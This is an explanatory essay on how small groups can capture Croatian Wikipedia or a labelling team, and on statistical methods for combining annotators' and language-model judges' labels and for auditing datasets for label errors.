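From about 2011 to 2020, a few administrators filled Croatian Wikipedia with far-right accounts of history. The best-known example is the article on Jasenovac, a concentration and extermination camp run by the Ustaše, the fascist movement that governed Croatia as a Nazi puppet state. Between 2017 and 2020, the article called it a "collection and labor camp" and gave deniers' low estimates of the number of victims the same weight as historians' figures.

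*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, by Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, describes how the group kept control. The site's founders gradually left between 2005 and 2007. For a while afterwards, one member of the new leadership was almost the only active bureaucrat, a user who can appoint and remove administrators. Another member appointed friends and moved decisions into private chat groups. The group used extra accounts to rig elections for administrator.

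Wikipedia usually guards against extra accounts with checkusers, editors who can see technical data such as the internet addresses behind an account. A volunteer who works across many editions told the researchers that the group had installed two checkusers of its own and that one of them later fabricated data.

Administrators blocked editors who objected. In one case an administrator cited a rule against hate speech to block someone who had pointed out the site's far-right bias. The site had no written policy on blocking, and as late as June 2021 its page about administrators didn't explain how to remove one.

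*Croatian Wikipedia*, a report by Smallbones for The Signpost, dates the first complaints by editors to about 2007 and the first news stories to 2010. Editors opened several requests for comment on Meta-Wiki, but for years these did not solve the problem. In November 2020, one of them ended with Kubura, the administrator who led the group, being banned from every Wikimedia site. By then, many of the other administrators had lost their posts.

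The Wikimedia Foundation then hired an outside expert, a native speaker who stayed anonymous. In a report published in June 2021, the expert called the case "project capture" and blamed the 2003 decision to create separate Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian editions alongside an existing Serbo-Croatian one, although speakers of all four can understand one another. Editors could then sort themselves by nationality and politics, which left fewer people with other views to object.

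The expert warned that the banned administrators might return under new names, and recommended that the four editions choose their administrators together and consider merging. The expert also called the failure of the RfCs on Meta-Wiki a significant weakness in how Wikipedia governs itself. Jan Eissfeldt, a manager at the Foundation, admitted that it "did not adequately understand" some of the risks. Smallbones credits the rescue mostly to volunteers, who had been trying for ten years with little help from the Foundation.

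### Why Serbian Wikipedia escaped

The split can't be the whole explanation, because Serbian Wikipedia came out of it too and nobody captured it. Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people to find out why. Five had worked mainly on Croatian Wikipedia, four on Serbian and one on English, and the other five had roles across many editions. The researchers arrived at three factors:

- Value as a target. Croatian and Serbian Wikipedia each had about 4 million readers' devices a month and a national story to fight over. Bosnian had about 1 million. Serbo-Croatian had about 2 million, but nationalists cared less about it because no nation identifies with it.
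- Openness. A founder of Serbian Wikipedia wanted to make people administrators after a month of editing and bureaucrats after two. On Croatian Wikipedia, people rose through personal ties to the leaders.
- Formal rules. Serbian Wikipedia had written procedures for removing administrators, and only accounts at least three months old with enough recent edits could vote for them. A local non-profit, Wikimedia Serbia, also brought in newcomers and outside attention.

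On this account, a project is most at risk if it is worth capturing, closed to newcomers and run on personal relationships, as Croatian Wikipedia was.

The explanation is reasonable, but two cases can't prove it. The editions differed in other ways, such as size. Serbian has about 7.3 million native speakers and Croatian 4.9 million, and since 2016 Serbian Wikipedia has averaged 318 active editors a month, compared with 181 for Croatian Wikipedia. Luck may also have mattered, because a single ambitious administrator who happened to join only one of the sites could produce the same outcome.

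The missing rules may also be partly a result of the capture, since administrators who have taken over a site have no reason to write rules for removing themselves. If extremists had taken over Serbian Wikipedia, the same facts could have supported the opposite explanation, that granting powers after a month let them in.

The interviews have limits too. People already knew the outcome when they described how events began, and a founder of the Serbian site supplied part of the account of the Croatian one. The researchers contacted two former Croatian administrators, but neither replied. None of the three researchers is fluent in the languages, so they held the interviews in English. They say they can't be sure the pattern holds elsewhere, and suggest that others test it with numbers. One way would be to score many editions on the three factors as they stood in, say, 2008, and then check which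 editions editors later reported as captured.

The study also doesn't show that Serbian Wikipedia's articles were accurate. All four editions had some nationalist bias, and an early Serbian article played down the Srebrenica massacre. Serbian Wikipedia differed in that its editors could still argue about such bias.

### Warning signs among people who label data

A few people can also take control of a labelling team. They may have strong opinions about what counts as offensive, or they may want to finish quickly and agree among themselves on easy answers. Wikipedia's cases suggest some warning signs that could be counted, though nobody seems to have tested whether these predict such a takeover in a labelling team.

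The first thing to check is who makes the final decision on disputed items. If three people out of 50 settle 80% of disputes, the dataset reflects the opinions they share. This may be unavoidable in a small team, and those three may be the best reviewers, so a high percentage is only a reason to look further. An outside expert can redo a random sample of their decisions without seeing the original answers.

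The team can also check whether dissenters leave sooner. Suppose 12 of the 40 reviewers who often disagree with the final label quit within six months (30%), but only 4 of the other 60 do (about 7%). Careless reviewers also disagree often, so the team should compare how those who left and those who stayed scored on gold labels set by people outside the group. If those who left did as well, the team is losing people who may have been right. A team that dismisses annotators for low agreement with the majority is causing this loss itself.

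Third, the team should record, for each appeal, whether the person who heard it had made or supported the original decision, and whether they opened the evidence. A low success rate alone can't show whether the original decisions were good or the reviewers were backing each other. Sending some appeals to two people separately, one inside the team and one outside, and comparing their decisions can help. The team should also record complaints dismissed as mere disagreements separately, because administrators on English Wikipedia often called a complaint a "content dispute" instead of reading the sources.

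Data teams can decide who reviews what, which gives them a defence that Wikipedia doesn't have. Suppose ten reviewers out of 100 always vote together, and each item gets five votes. If a program assigns reviewers at random, the ten will have a majority on about 0.7% of items. If reviewers pick their own items, as Wikipedia's editors do, the ten can get a majority on any item they choose. Random assignment won't help if the ten also write the guidelines or hear the appeals. A team that pays strangers online should still check that 100 accounts belong to 100 people.

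A captured team is unlikely to report itself, so reviewers need a way to complain to someone outside it. Two ordinary editors did fix the Warsaw camp article before any newspaper wrote about it. But the committee opened its 2023 case on the wider dispute over Poland only after two academics, Grabowski and Klein, published their essay, and Croatian editors needed volunteers from other editions to remove their administrators. The outsider needs both authority and knowledge of the subject. Grabowski and Klein knew the history but couldn't make anyone change the articles. The committee wouldn't rule on the history, although it could ban editors.

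## Combining the judgments of several reviewers

Even a team of honest reviewers with no clique in control has to combine several answers to the same item into one label. Most teams take a majority vote. This relies on the third claim in the argument from precedent, that agreement signals truth. A theorem from 1785 gives conditions under which it does.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote, where one answer is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives two conditions for the theorem:

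- Independence: whether one voter is right makes no difference to the chance that another is right.
- Competence: every voter has the same probability p of being right, and p is more than one half.

If n people vote, and n is odd, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here k is the number of correct votes, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the n people are right. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time, all three are right on 51.2% of items and exactly two on 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%. With five such reviewers the majority is right on 94.2%, and the figure approaches 100% as the group grows. If p is below one half, the same formula implies that the majority of a large group is almost certainly wrong.

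Keeping votes secret isn't enough to make them independent, because reviewers may still share a textbook or a faulty guideline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes requiring independence only among cases where the shared influences are the same. But some of those cases will involve misleading evidence, which makes most people wrong more often than right, so the competence condition fails. It's hard to satisfy both conditions at once. In a more realistic version of the theorem, a very large group gets the answer right when its evidence supports the correct answer and wrong when the evidence is misleading.

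### What a few misleading items do to a majority vote

Suppose five reviewers each judge two datasets and are right on 79.5% of the items in both. In the first, every item is equally hard. In the second, each reviewer is right 85% of the time on nine tenths of the items and 30% of the time on the remaining tenth, which are misleading. The reviewers err independently within each kind of item. The table shows how often the majority is wrong in each dataset.

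| Number of reviewers | All items equally hard | One item in ten misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| 5 | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| 11 | 1.3% | 9.5% |
| 101 | under 0.1% | 10.0% |

As more reviewers vote, the error rate falls towards zero in the first dataset but never gets far below 10% in the second. With eleven reviewers, the second dataset's error rate is slightly below 10%, because their combined vote corrects nearly all the ordinary mistakes and still occasionally gets a misleading item right by chance. With more reviewers, those lucky results disappear and the error rate rises back to 10%.

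A team could not tell these datasets apart from its reviewers' average accuracy alone. Requiring unanimity would not protect the team either, because when all five reviewers agree, they are wrong 0.1% of the time in the first dataset and 4.1% in the second, about 35 times as often. The reviewers are also unanimous on only 42% of the second dataset, so a team that kept only those items would lose most of its data. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) describes the same trade-off for committees of language models, where a unanimity rule lets fewer bad proposals through but rejects more good ones. The best rule depends on whether accepting bad items or rejecting good ones does more harm.

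Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, distinguish errors caused by a difficult item from errors caused by the annotator, who may not know medicine or may be tired. Extra votes are good at cancelling an annotator's errors, because another reviewer will probably know more medicine or be less tired, but they do little to correct errors caused by a misleading item.

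### Estimating reliability without gold labels

A majority vote counts a careless reviewer as much as a careful one. With enough gold labels, a team could score its reviewers and give the better ones more weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each reviewer's error rates without gold labels. They were thinking of medical records, in which the true answer about a patient may not be available.

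If the team knew the true labels, it could work out who was reliable, and if it knew who was reliable, it could make a better guess at the labels. The method starts with a rough guess and goes back and forth:

1. Guess the labels, usually from the share of votes each answer received.
2. Score every reviewer against those guesses. For a yes-or-no task, this means working out how often the reviewer says "yes" when the answer seems to be yes, and how often when it seems to be no. Also work out how common each answer is.
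3. Guess the labels again. For each possible answer, take how common it is and multiply by the chance that each reviewer would have voted as they did if it were true. Then scale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the formulas for combining reviewers' judgments. For three reviewers, the probability that answer k is correct is proportional to πₖ · θ₁ · θ₂ · θ₃, where πₖ is how common k is and each θ is one reviewer's chance of voting as they did if k is correct.

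For example, suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common, Ana is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Cleo are each right 60% of the time. Ana votes "yes" and the others vote "no". The score for "yes" is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and the score for "no" is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. So the probability of "yes" is 80%, and the method's result is "yes" even though most of the reviewers voted "no".

The Dawid–Skene method works well when reviewers differ in skill and make mistakes independently. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with 12 annotators, two of them adversarial. With three votes per item, Dawid–Skene got 88.2% of labels right, compared with 81.2% for a majority vote. When mediocre annotators replaced the adversarial ones, the gap shrank to about 3 percentage points.

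The method can fail when reviewers make the same mistakes. As *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains, it assumes that reviewers' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. Suppose 10 of 100 items are misleading. Four reviewers each get 81 of the 90 ordinary items right and all 10 misleading ones wrong, so their true accuracy is 81%. A fifth also gets 81 ordinary items right but gets the 10 misleading ones right too, for a true accuracy of 91%. The method first guesses the labels by majority vote. For simplicity, suppose the majority is right on every ordinary item and wrong on every misleading one. Measured against those labels, the four reviewers score 91% and the fifth scores 81%, so in the next round the method gives the best reviewer the least weight.

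This can happen with language models too. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) reports that classical methods of this kind ranked AI agents by accuracy the wrong way round when many of them ran on the same underlying model. Giving less weight to agents that tend to agree corrected the ranking and beat a majority vote. But it made the results worse when the largest group of similar agents was also the most accurate, and the researchers found no statistic that could tell the two situations apart without labels. Using just 20 labelled questions to pick the best single agent beat every method of combining the agents' answers.

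Adding the difficulty of each item to the model doesn't solve this problem. GLAD, an extension of Dawid–Skene, sets the chance of a correct vote at 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the annotator's ability and β is how easy the item is. At β = 0, everyone is guessing. To describe an item that fools able annotators, β would have to be negative. But on a yes-or-no question, annotators vote the same way on a misleading item whose answer is "yes" as on an easy item whose answer is "no". To tell these apart, somebody has to find out the true answer to at least some items.

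### How often language models make the same mistake

Many teams now use several models as judges instead of several people, often choosing models from different companies in the hope that they will make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two public collections of multiple-choice answers. In one, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among the three wrong options. In the other, which covered 349 models, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

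Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. The same wrong options probably mislead them. Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others, and the judges overrated models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own.

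Studies from 2026 have measured how much a panel of models loses this way. A common measure is the number of independent votes a panel is worth, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges are worth nine votes if ρ is 0 and one vote if ρ is 1. In the worked example, the misleading tenth produces a correlation of about 0.17, so the five reviewers are worth about three independent votes.

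In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were worth only 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Their unanimous judgments were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting recovered at most 11% of what the panel lost through its shared errors.

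Kohli's correct answers were the majority choices of 100 human annotators, so "wrong" there means disagreeing with most people. On an ambiguous pair of sentences the models may have had a point. This problem is smaller for questions with a definite answer, but shared errors turn up there as well:

- On Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions.
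- Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models. All of them failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, so no way of choosing among their answers could have been right more than 94.8% of the time.
- The errors of three models that forecast future events had an average correlation of 0.77, according to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which puts the usual range for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

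Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three leading models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, on picking the better of two replies. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Adding weaker models to a panel of leading ones made its errors more independent, but on this test a mixed panel of eleven was less accurate (91.5%) than the three leading models together (93.3%).

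Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation may not buy much. If two judges wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, they both accept the same false claim at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term depends only on how often each judge errs, so two inaccurate judges will often be wrong together even if their errors are unrelated. In the main comparison, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the models' judgments, that share rose slightly.

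Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without labels. They give each judge a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two judges both accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false claim. The check misses errors where judges accept the false claim and reject the true one, and a judge trained to be consistent will make most of its errors that way.

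Results are better when the judges can see the evidence. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven models, each with three different prompts, to check whether a product description supported a stated fact, such as the product's colour. These 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 votes, but their majority agreed with the final labels 95.0% of the time, more often than any single judge did. An expert checked 100 items on which all 21 judges agreed and overturned none of the verdicts. If those verdicts had been as unreliable as the unanimous ones in the worked example, the chance of finding no errors would have been under 2%.

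That sample included only items where the judges also agreed with the label assigned when the item was made, which probably removed some of the harder cases. The 95.0% is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers accepted most of those labels without a human check. Even so, judges reading a product description mostly make slips, which other judges can outvote, whereas voting can't correct a falsehood that all the judges have learned and are repeating from memory.

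The table compares majority votes with the best single judge in three of these studies.

| Task | Judges | Majority vote right | Best single judge right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing sentences, first dataset (Kohli) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Comparing sentences, second dataset (Kohli) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Colombian law (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*) | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Product descriptions (Scarinci and colleagues) | 21 | 95.0% | Below 95.0% |

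A team without gold labels can't know which judge is best, so a majority vote may still be reasonable. It is safer than picking one judge at random.

### Crowd workers who ask a model

People's errors are usually less correlated than models' errors, which is one reason to pay for human votes. By Kohli's measure, human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the three datasets where the models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. But a crowd worker can paste the task into a chatbot. If three of five workers copy the same model's answers, those answers win every vote, even though the team paid five people.

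The best-known estimate, from 2023, is that 33–46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used a language model to summarise text. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms in July and August 2025 and recorded what people copied and pasted. They flagged 8% of the 50 participants on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, and 83.7% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants came from closely related internet addresses, so some may have been the same person or a coordinated group.

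These numbers come from small samples, and Xu and Malkin had no way to confirm who had used a model. The numbers are also for written answers. A worker who only has to click "oak" or "beech" saves less effort by asking a chatbot and leaves fewer traces, so the rate for labelling could be quite different.

The countermeasures had mixed results. On Prolific, the researchers asked a group of 50 people not to use AI, and none were flagged, but only four were flagged in the ordinary group, so the difference could be luck. On Mechanical Turk, they blocked copying and pasting, but at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use a model, and 29.4% gave poor answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Ordinary checks catch some suspected model users. Only 67.4% of them passed a simple reading test, compared with 90.9% of everyone else, perhaps because the suspected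 users clicked through the multiple-choice questions without reading them.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026 for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowds, 44 suspected that a model had written some of them. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of this survey.

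For multiple-choice labels, where there is no writing style to examine, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, suggest comparing workers' answers with a model's. The team first has a model label the items. Among the photos the model labels "oak", two workers who copy the model will always answer "oak", so their answers match as often on two different photos as on the same photo. Two workers who look at the photos will match more often on the same photo, because both will notice when it is really a beech. A worker's score is the difference between these two rates, so a worker who copies scores about zero.

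In simulations, this method held up better than older ones when a crowd mixed honest workers with copiers. It is weaker if the workers use a model that answers differently from the team's, or if they do some of the work themselves and strategically combine their answers with the model's. It also doesn't test whether answers are true, so honest workers who all mistook the same beech for an oak would agree with one another and score well.

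### Letting reviewers discuss

Wikipedia's editors settle disputes by giving reasons, which a silent vote leaves out. Discussion lets a reviewer point out something the others missed. Several experiments have tested whether discussion helps, and the answer depends a good deal on what people see and when.

In 2011 Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut, Frank Schweitzer and Dirk Helbing published an experiment in which they paid 144 students in Zurich for accurate estimates of facts about geography and crime. Each student answered alone and then revised the answer four times. Between rounds, some students saw the average of the others' answers, some saw every answer, and some saw neither. When students saw other people's answers, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's combined estimate did not become more accurate. If reviewers of training data converged in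 the same way, a team that measured quality by agreement would think the labels had improved.

The psychologist Simon Farrell replied that the typical individual in the experiment got closer to the truth by moving towards the others' answers. Both findings can hold, because seeing the group's answer helps a person who is far off but gives the group no new evidence. *A Design Calculus for δ-margin Majority Voting* (2021) estimates how correlation between votes affects a scheme that keeps collecting votes until one answer has a set lead. In its simulations, a correlation of 0.10 changed the quality of the result by about 2 percentage points, and a correlation of 0.30 changed it by about 8. It advises hiding earlier votes from later voters, which English Wikipedia's deletion debates don't do.

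Exchanging reasons had better results. In 2016, Ryan Drapeau, Lydia Chilton, Jonathan Bragg and Daniel Weld presented MicroTalk, a system in which crowd workers first answer alone. Some of them write down their reasons. A worker then sees an argument for the opposite answer and can reconsider. Workers had to decide whether a sentence states a particular relation, such as that a person lived in a place. The researchers reported that the arguments improved individual workers' accuracy by 20%.

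Three years later, Chilton, Bragg and Weld worked with Quanze Chen on a successor called Cicero, which puts two workers who disagree into a live chat. On a similar task, one-off written arguments raised workers' accuracy by 6.8 percentage points and live discussion raised it by 16.7. On a word-association game with many possible answers, Cicero raised accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%. The smaller gain from written arguments suggests that the benefit varies a lot with the workers and the items. Live chat also needs two people who disagree to be online at once, so it is slow and expensive for a large dataset.

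In the largest of these experiments, published in 2018, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues put general-knowledge questions to 5,180 people at a public event in Buenos Aires. The questions had numerical answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on an answer to each. The average of the answers from four groups, or 20 people, was more accurate than the average of the thousands of answers people had given alone.

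The Zurich students saw numbers without reasons, while the people in Buenos Aires could explain how they had reached theirs. This plausibly explains the different results, though the experiments differed in other ways too. The groups in Buenos Aires also discussed separately, so a bad argument in one couldn't spread to the others. Both experiments averaged numerical estimates. Labels such as "oak" and "beech" can't be averaged, so MicroTalk and Cicero are closer to ordinary labelling.

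Discussion can't supply evidence that nobody in the group has, such as the testimony that the Haymarket textbook left out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who already reason alike and know the same things gain little from talking. Discussion also makes the final votes less independent, so a team should keep the private answers and use those to measure how often its reviewers disagree.

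### Requiring agreement across a divide

If most of the reviewers support one political party, they may all mark a false claim about the other party as true, and a majority vote will approve it. The social network X uses a different rule for Community Notes, short corrections that users write under misleading posts. Other users rate each note as helpful or not, and X shows it only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

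The company's researchers described the method in 2022. A program predicts each rating as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ.

Here μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generously user u rates, and iₙ is how helpful note n seems to people in general. The last term, fᵤ · fₙ, accounts for taste. The program gives each user a position fᵤ and each note a position fₙ on a scale that it works out from past ratings, without any information about users' politics. If only users at one end of the scale like a note, fᵤ · fₙ accounts for their ratings and iₙ stays low, but iₙ rises if users at both ends like it. In the published version, a note needed an iₙ of at least 0.40 to appear.

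Notes that pass seem to be accurate, at least on COVID-19 vaccines. A 2024 study in the medical journal JAMA checked a sample of 205 notes on that subject and rated 97.5% of them entirely accurate. But the rule is slow and rejects many notes. A 2025 analysis by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that more than 90% of notes never appeared. Some of those were bad or had too few ratings. Others were probably correct and stayed hidden because one side didn't like them. In a labelling project, each hidden note would correspond to a disputed item left without a label.

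The rule also can't catch a mistake that both sides make. Left-wing and right-wing readers would have been equally likely to believe that a coati was a "Brazilian aardvark".

Hossain and colleagues tested a similar idea on model judges. When a known group of judges shared a weakness, such as favouring whichever reply comes first, the researchers ranked items by how many judges outside that group supported the result. When nearly all the judges shared an error, they used a different filter. No fixed rule they tested was best in both situations, so they used a small set of trusted labels to choose the rule. On eight fact-checking datasets, this procedure chose a plain majority vote every time, so the special rules may rarely be needed.

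### Choosing a remedy

The right method depends on which mistakes the reviewers are making.

| Kind of error | What helps | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Slips that differ between reviewers | More separate votes | Misleading items |
| A few careless or biased reviewers | Dawid–Skene, or weights based on gold labels | Mistakes that most reviewers share |
| Evidence that only some reviewers noticed | Private answers, then an exchange of reasons | Evidence that nobody has |
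| A mistake common in one group | Requiring support from outside the group | Mistakes common to both groups, and many unsettled items |
| Workers copying the same model | Scores that discount the model's answers, or a different platform | Workers who hide it well |
| A mistake that nearly everyone makes | An expert, or a source the reviewers didn't have | The expert's own errors |

A team can use a modest number of gold labels to find out which row it is in. Suppose the team in the worked example has an expert label 100 random items. The majority of its five reviewers will be wrong on about 11 of them, and the team can collect ten more votes on each of those. On two or three items, the majority will probably switch to the right answer, because the first five reviewers had been unlucky. On the other eight or so, it will usually stay wrong, often by a wider margin. The team should stop collecting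 votes for items like those and find out what is misleading people.

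## Checking a labelled dataset for errors

An expert who labels 100 random items for a team is doing a small audit. An audit estimates how many of a dataset's accepted labels are wrong. It takes far less work than relabelling everything, because the estimate's precision depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the dataset's size.

### How to run an audit

1. Draw a random sample of accepted labels. It should include old items and items on which the reviewers were unanimous.
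2. Hide the existing label from the auditors, along with earlier votes and any model's suggestion. People tend to confirm a plausible answer that is already in front of them. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers on annotation, describe this "anchoring" as a common problem when people check a model's labels instead of writing their own.
3. Have at least two qualified people label each item afresh, working separately. They need more time and better sources than the original reviewers had, and they must be free to answer "cannot tell".
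4. Ask auditors who disagree to explain their reasons and try to settle the item. If they can't, record it as unsettled. Then compare their answers with the existing labels.
5. Mix in some items whose right answers the team already knows, some of them carrying a wrong label. Count how many wrong labels the auditors fail to notice and how many right ones they reject.
6. Use those two counts to correct the estimate.

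Teams often skip the last two steps, which amounts to assuming that the auditors are never wrong.

### Correcting for the auditors' own mistakes

Let p be the true share of wrong labels and q the share that the auditors call wrong. Let m be the share of wrong labels they miss and a the share of correct labels they reject by mistake. The auditors' count is made up of real errors they caught and false alarms:

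q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a, so p = (q − a) / (1 − m − a).

Suppose the auditors miss 29% of wrong labels and never mark a correct label as wrong. If they mark 15 of 300 labels as wrong, or 5%, the corrected estimate is 0.05 / 0.71, or about 7%. In a dataset of 10,000 labels, that is about 700 wrong labels rather than 500.

The same correction applies when an audit finds no errors. If 1% of labels were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean sample of 300 therefore puts an upper bound of about 1% on the error rate, at 95% confidence. But if auditors miss 29% of errors, that bound covers only the errors they can recognise, and the bound on all errors is 1% / 0.71, or about 1.4%.

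False alarms matter most when errors are rare. If the same auditors also rejected 2% of correct labels, an observed error rate of 5% would mean a true rate of about 4.3%. An observed rate of 2% could consist entirely of correct labels that they had wrongly rejected.

The 29% comes from *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026), a November study of image datasets. One volunteer checked the labels of 450 images, including 30 whose correct labels were already known. Of those 30 images, 15 had wrong labels. The volunteer couldn't decide about one of the wrong labels and accepted 4 of the other 14 (29%), but rejected none of the 15 right ones.

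Four misses out of 14 wrong labels is very little evidence, and is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 8% to 58%. If these auditors find that 5% of labels are wrong, the true figure could be between 5.5% and 12%. Sampling adds more uncertainty, since auditors who find 15 wrong labels in a sample of 300 might find a rate of about 3% to 8% if they checked the whole dataset. The auditors raised no false alarms, but with only 15 right labels in the test, their true false-alarm rate could be as high as 18%. A team that wants to know its auditors' miss rate to within 10 percentage points needs about 80 wrong labels in the test.

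The volunteer also saw each existing label while judging whether it was right, so anchoring may have contributed to the misses. An auditor who labels the images afresh might miss fewer errors. The 29% is a good reason to measure auditors' miss rates, but it isn't a reliable estimate of the rate for other teams.

Guo also slipped in 20 repeats of earlier images. The volunteer gave a definite answer both times on 12 of them, and all 12 pairs matched, so someone can be consistent and still overlook wrong labels. Repeats are still worth including because they expose careless work with little extra effort. Few papers report this check. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 out of more than 80,000 in an archive of language-technology research.

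Unclear items can matter more than any of these corrections. Guo's volunteer marked 28% of the images "unclear". In a sample of 200 images from one dataset, ImageNet-A, the volunteer decided 140 and called 14 (10%) of those labels wrong. The error rate for the whole sample could be anywhere from 7%, if all 60 unclear labels are right, to 37%, if all of them are wrong. Publishing only the 10% would hide most of this uncertainty.

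### Errors in well-known test sets

The study that drew most attention to label errors is *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), in which Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. A program flagged items for which a trained model confidently predicted a different label, and crowd workers checked them. About half of the flagged labels were wrong. The researchers estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across the ten sets. As Guo notes, they also showed that such errors can change which model ranks higher.

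One of the ten was ImageNet, a collection of photos sorted into 1,000 categories. People have since relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice. The original labels are wrong for 11.1% of images according to one relabelling and 15.7% according to the other. The two relabellings agree on only 86% of images about whether the original label is right, so even a careful relabelling is not a perfect standard.

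In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) audited four datasets that test whether one text is factually consistent with another. They took 160 items from each and had a group of four language models label them. When the models disagreed with the existing label, two of the researchers relabelled the item without seeing either answer, then discussed any items on which they differed.

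| Dataset | Task | Models disagreed with the label | Label was wrong | Lower bound for the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 15.8% |
| VitaminC | Fact-checking | 17.5% | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 3.0% |

In one item, a passage described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. The dataset labelled the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with the passage.

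These rates are probably too low, because nobody checked the items where the models' answer matched the label. If the models and the original annotator had made the same mistake, the item counted as correct. The models were also a poor substitute for the experts. When the models' answer differed from the label, the label was wrong only 46% of the time across the four datasets. This rose to over two thirds when the models' confidence was above 95%.

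Nahum and colleagues report that models score up to 15% better on the corrected labels. Some of that rise follows from the method, because a label could change only if the models had disagreed with it. Corrections could therefore raise the group's score but never lower it. A fair comparison would also need to include the wrong labels that the models had agreed with.

Checking suspicious items first is a sensible way to find errors to fix. Guo took the images where 66 image classifiers all disagreed with the label and found that 61% of them had wrong labels, compared with 11.1% of images overall. But a team needs a random sample to estimate the error rate of the whole dataset, and can't use the rate among suspicious items.

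### Humanity's Last Exam

Guo's result is a warning to anyone who builds a test by keeping the questions that models fail. Suppose experts submit 100 questions, five of which have a wrong official answer, and a model correctly answers 80% of the other 95. The builder keeps the 19 good questions that the model failed, and probably all five bad ones too, because a model that answers those correctly is marked wrong. The share of bad questions would then rise from 5% to 21%.

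Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 very difficult questions, which its organisers selected partly because leading models failed them. According to Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) in *Humanity's Last Exam*, reviewers were to spend three to five minutes on each submitted question. They didn't have to verify an answer if that would take more than five minutes, and few people can confirm a research-level chemistry answer in that time.

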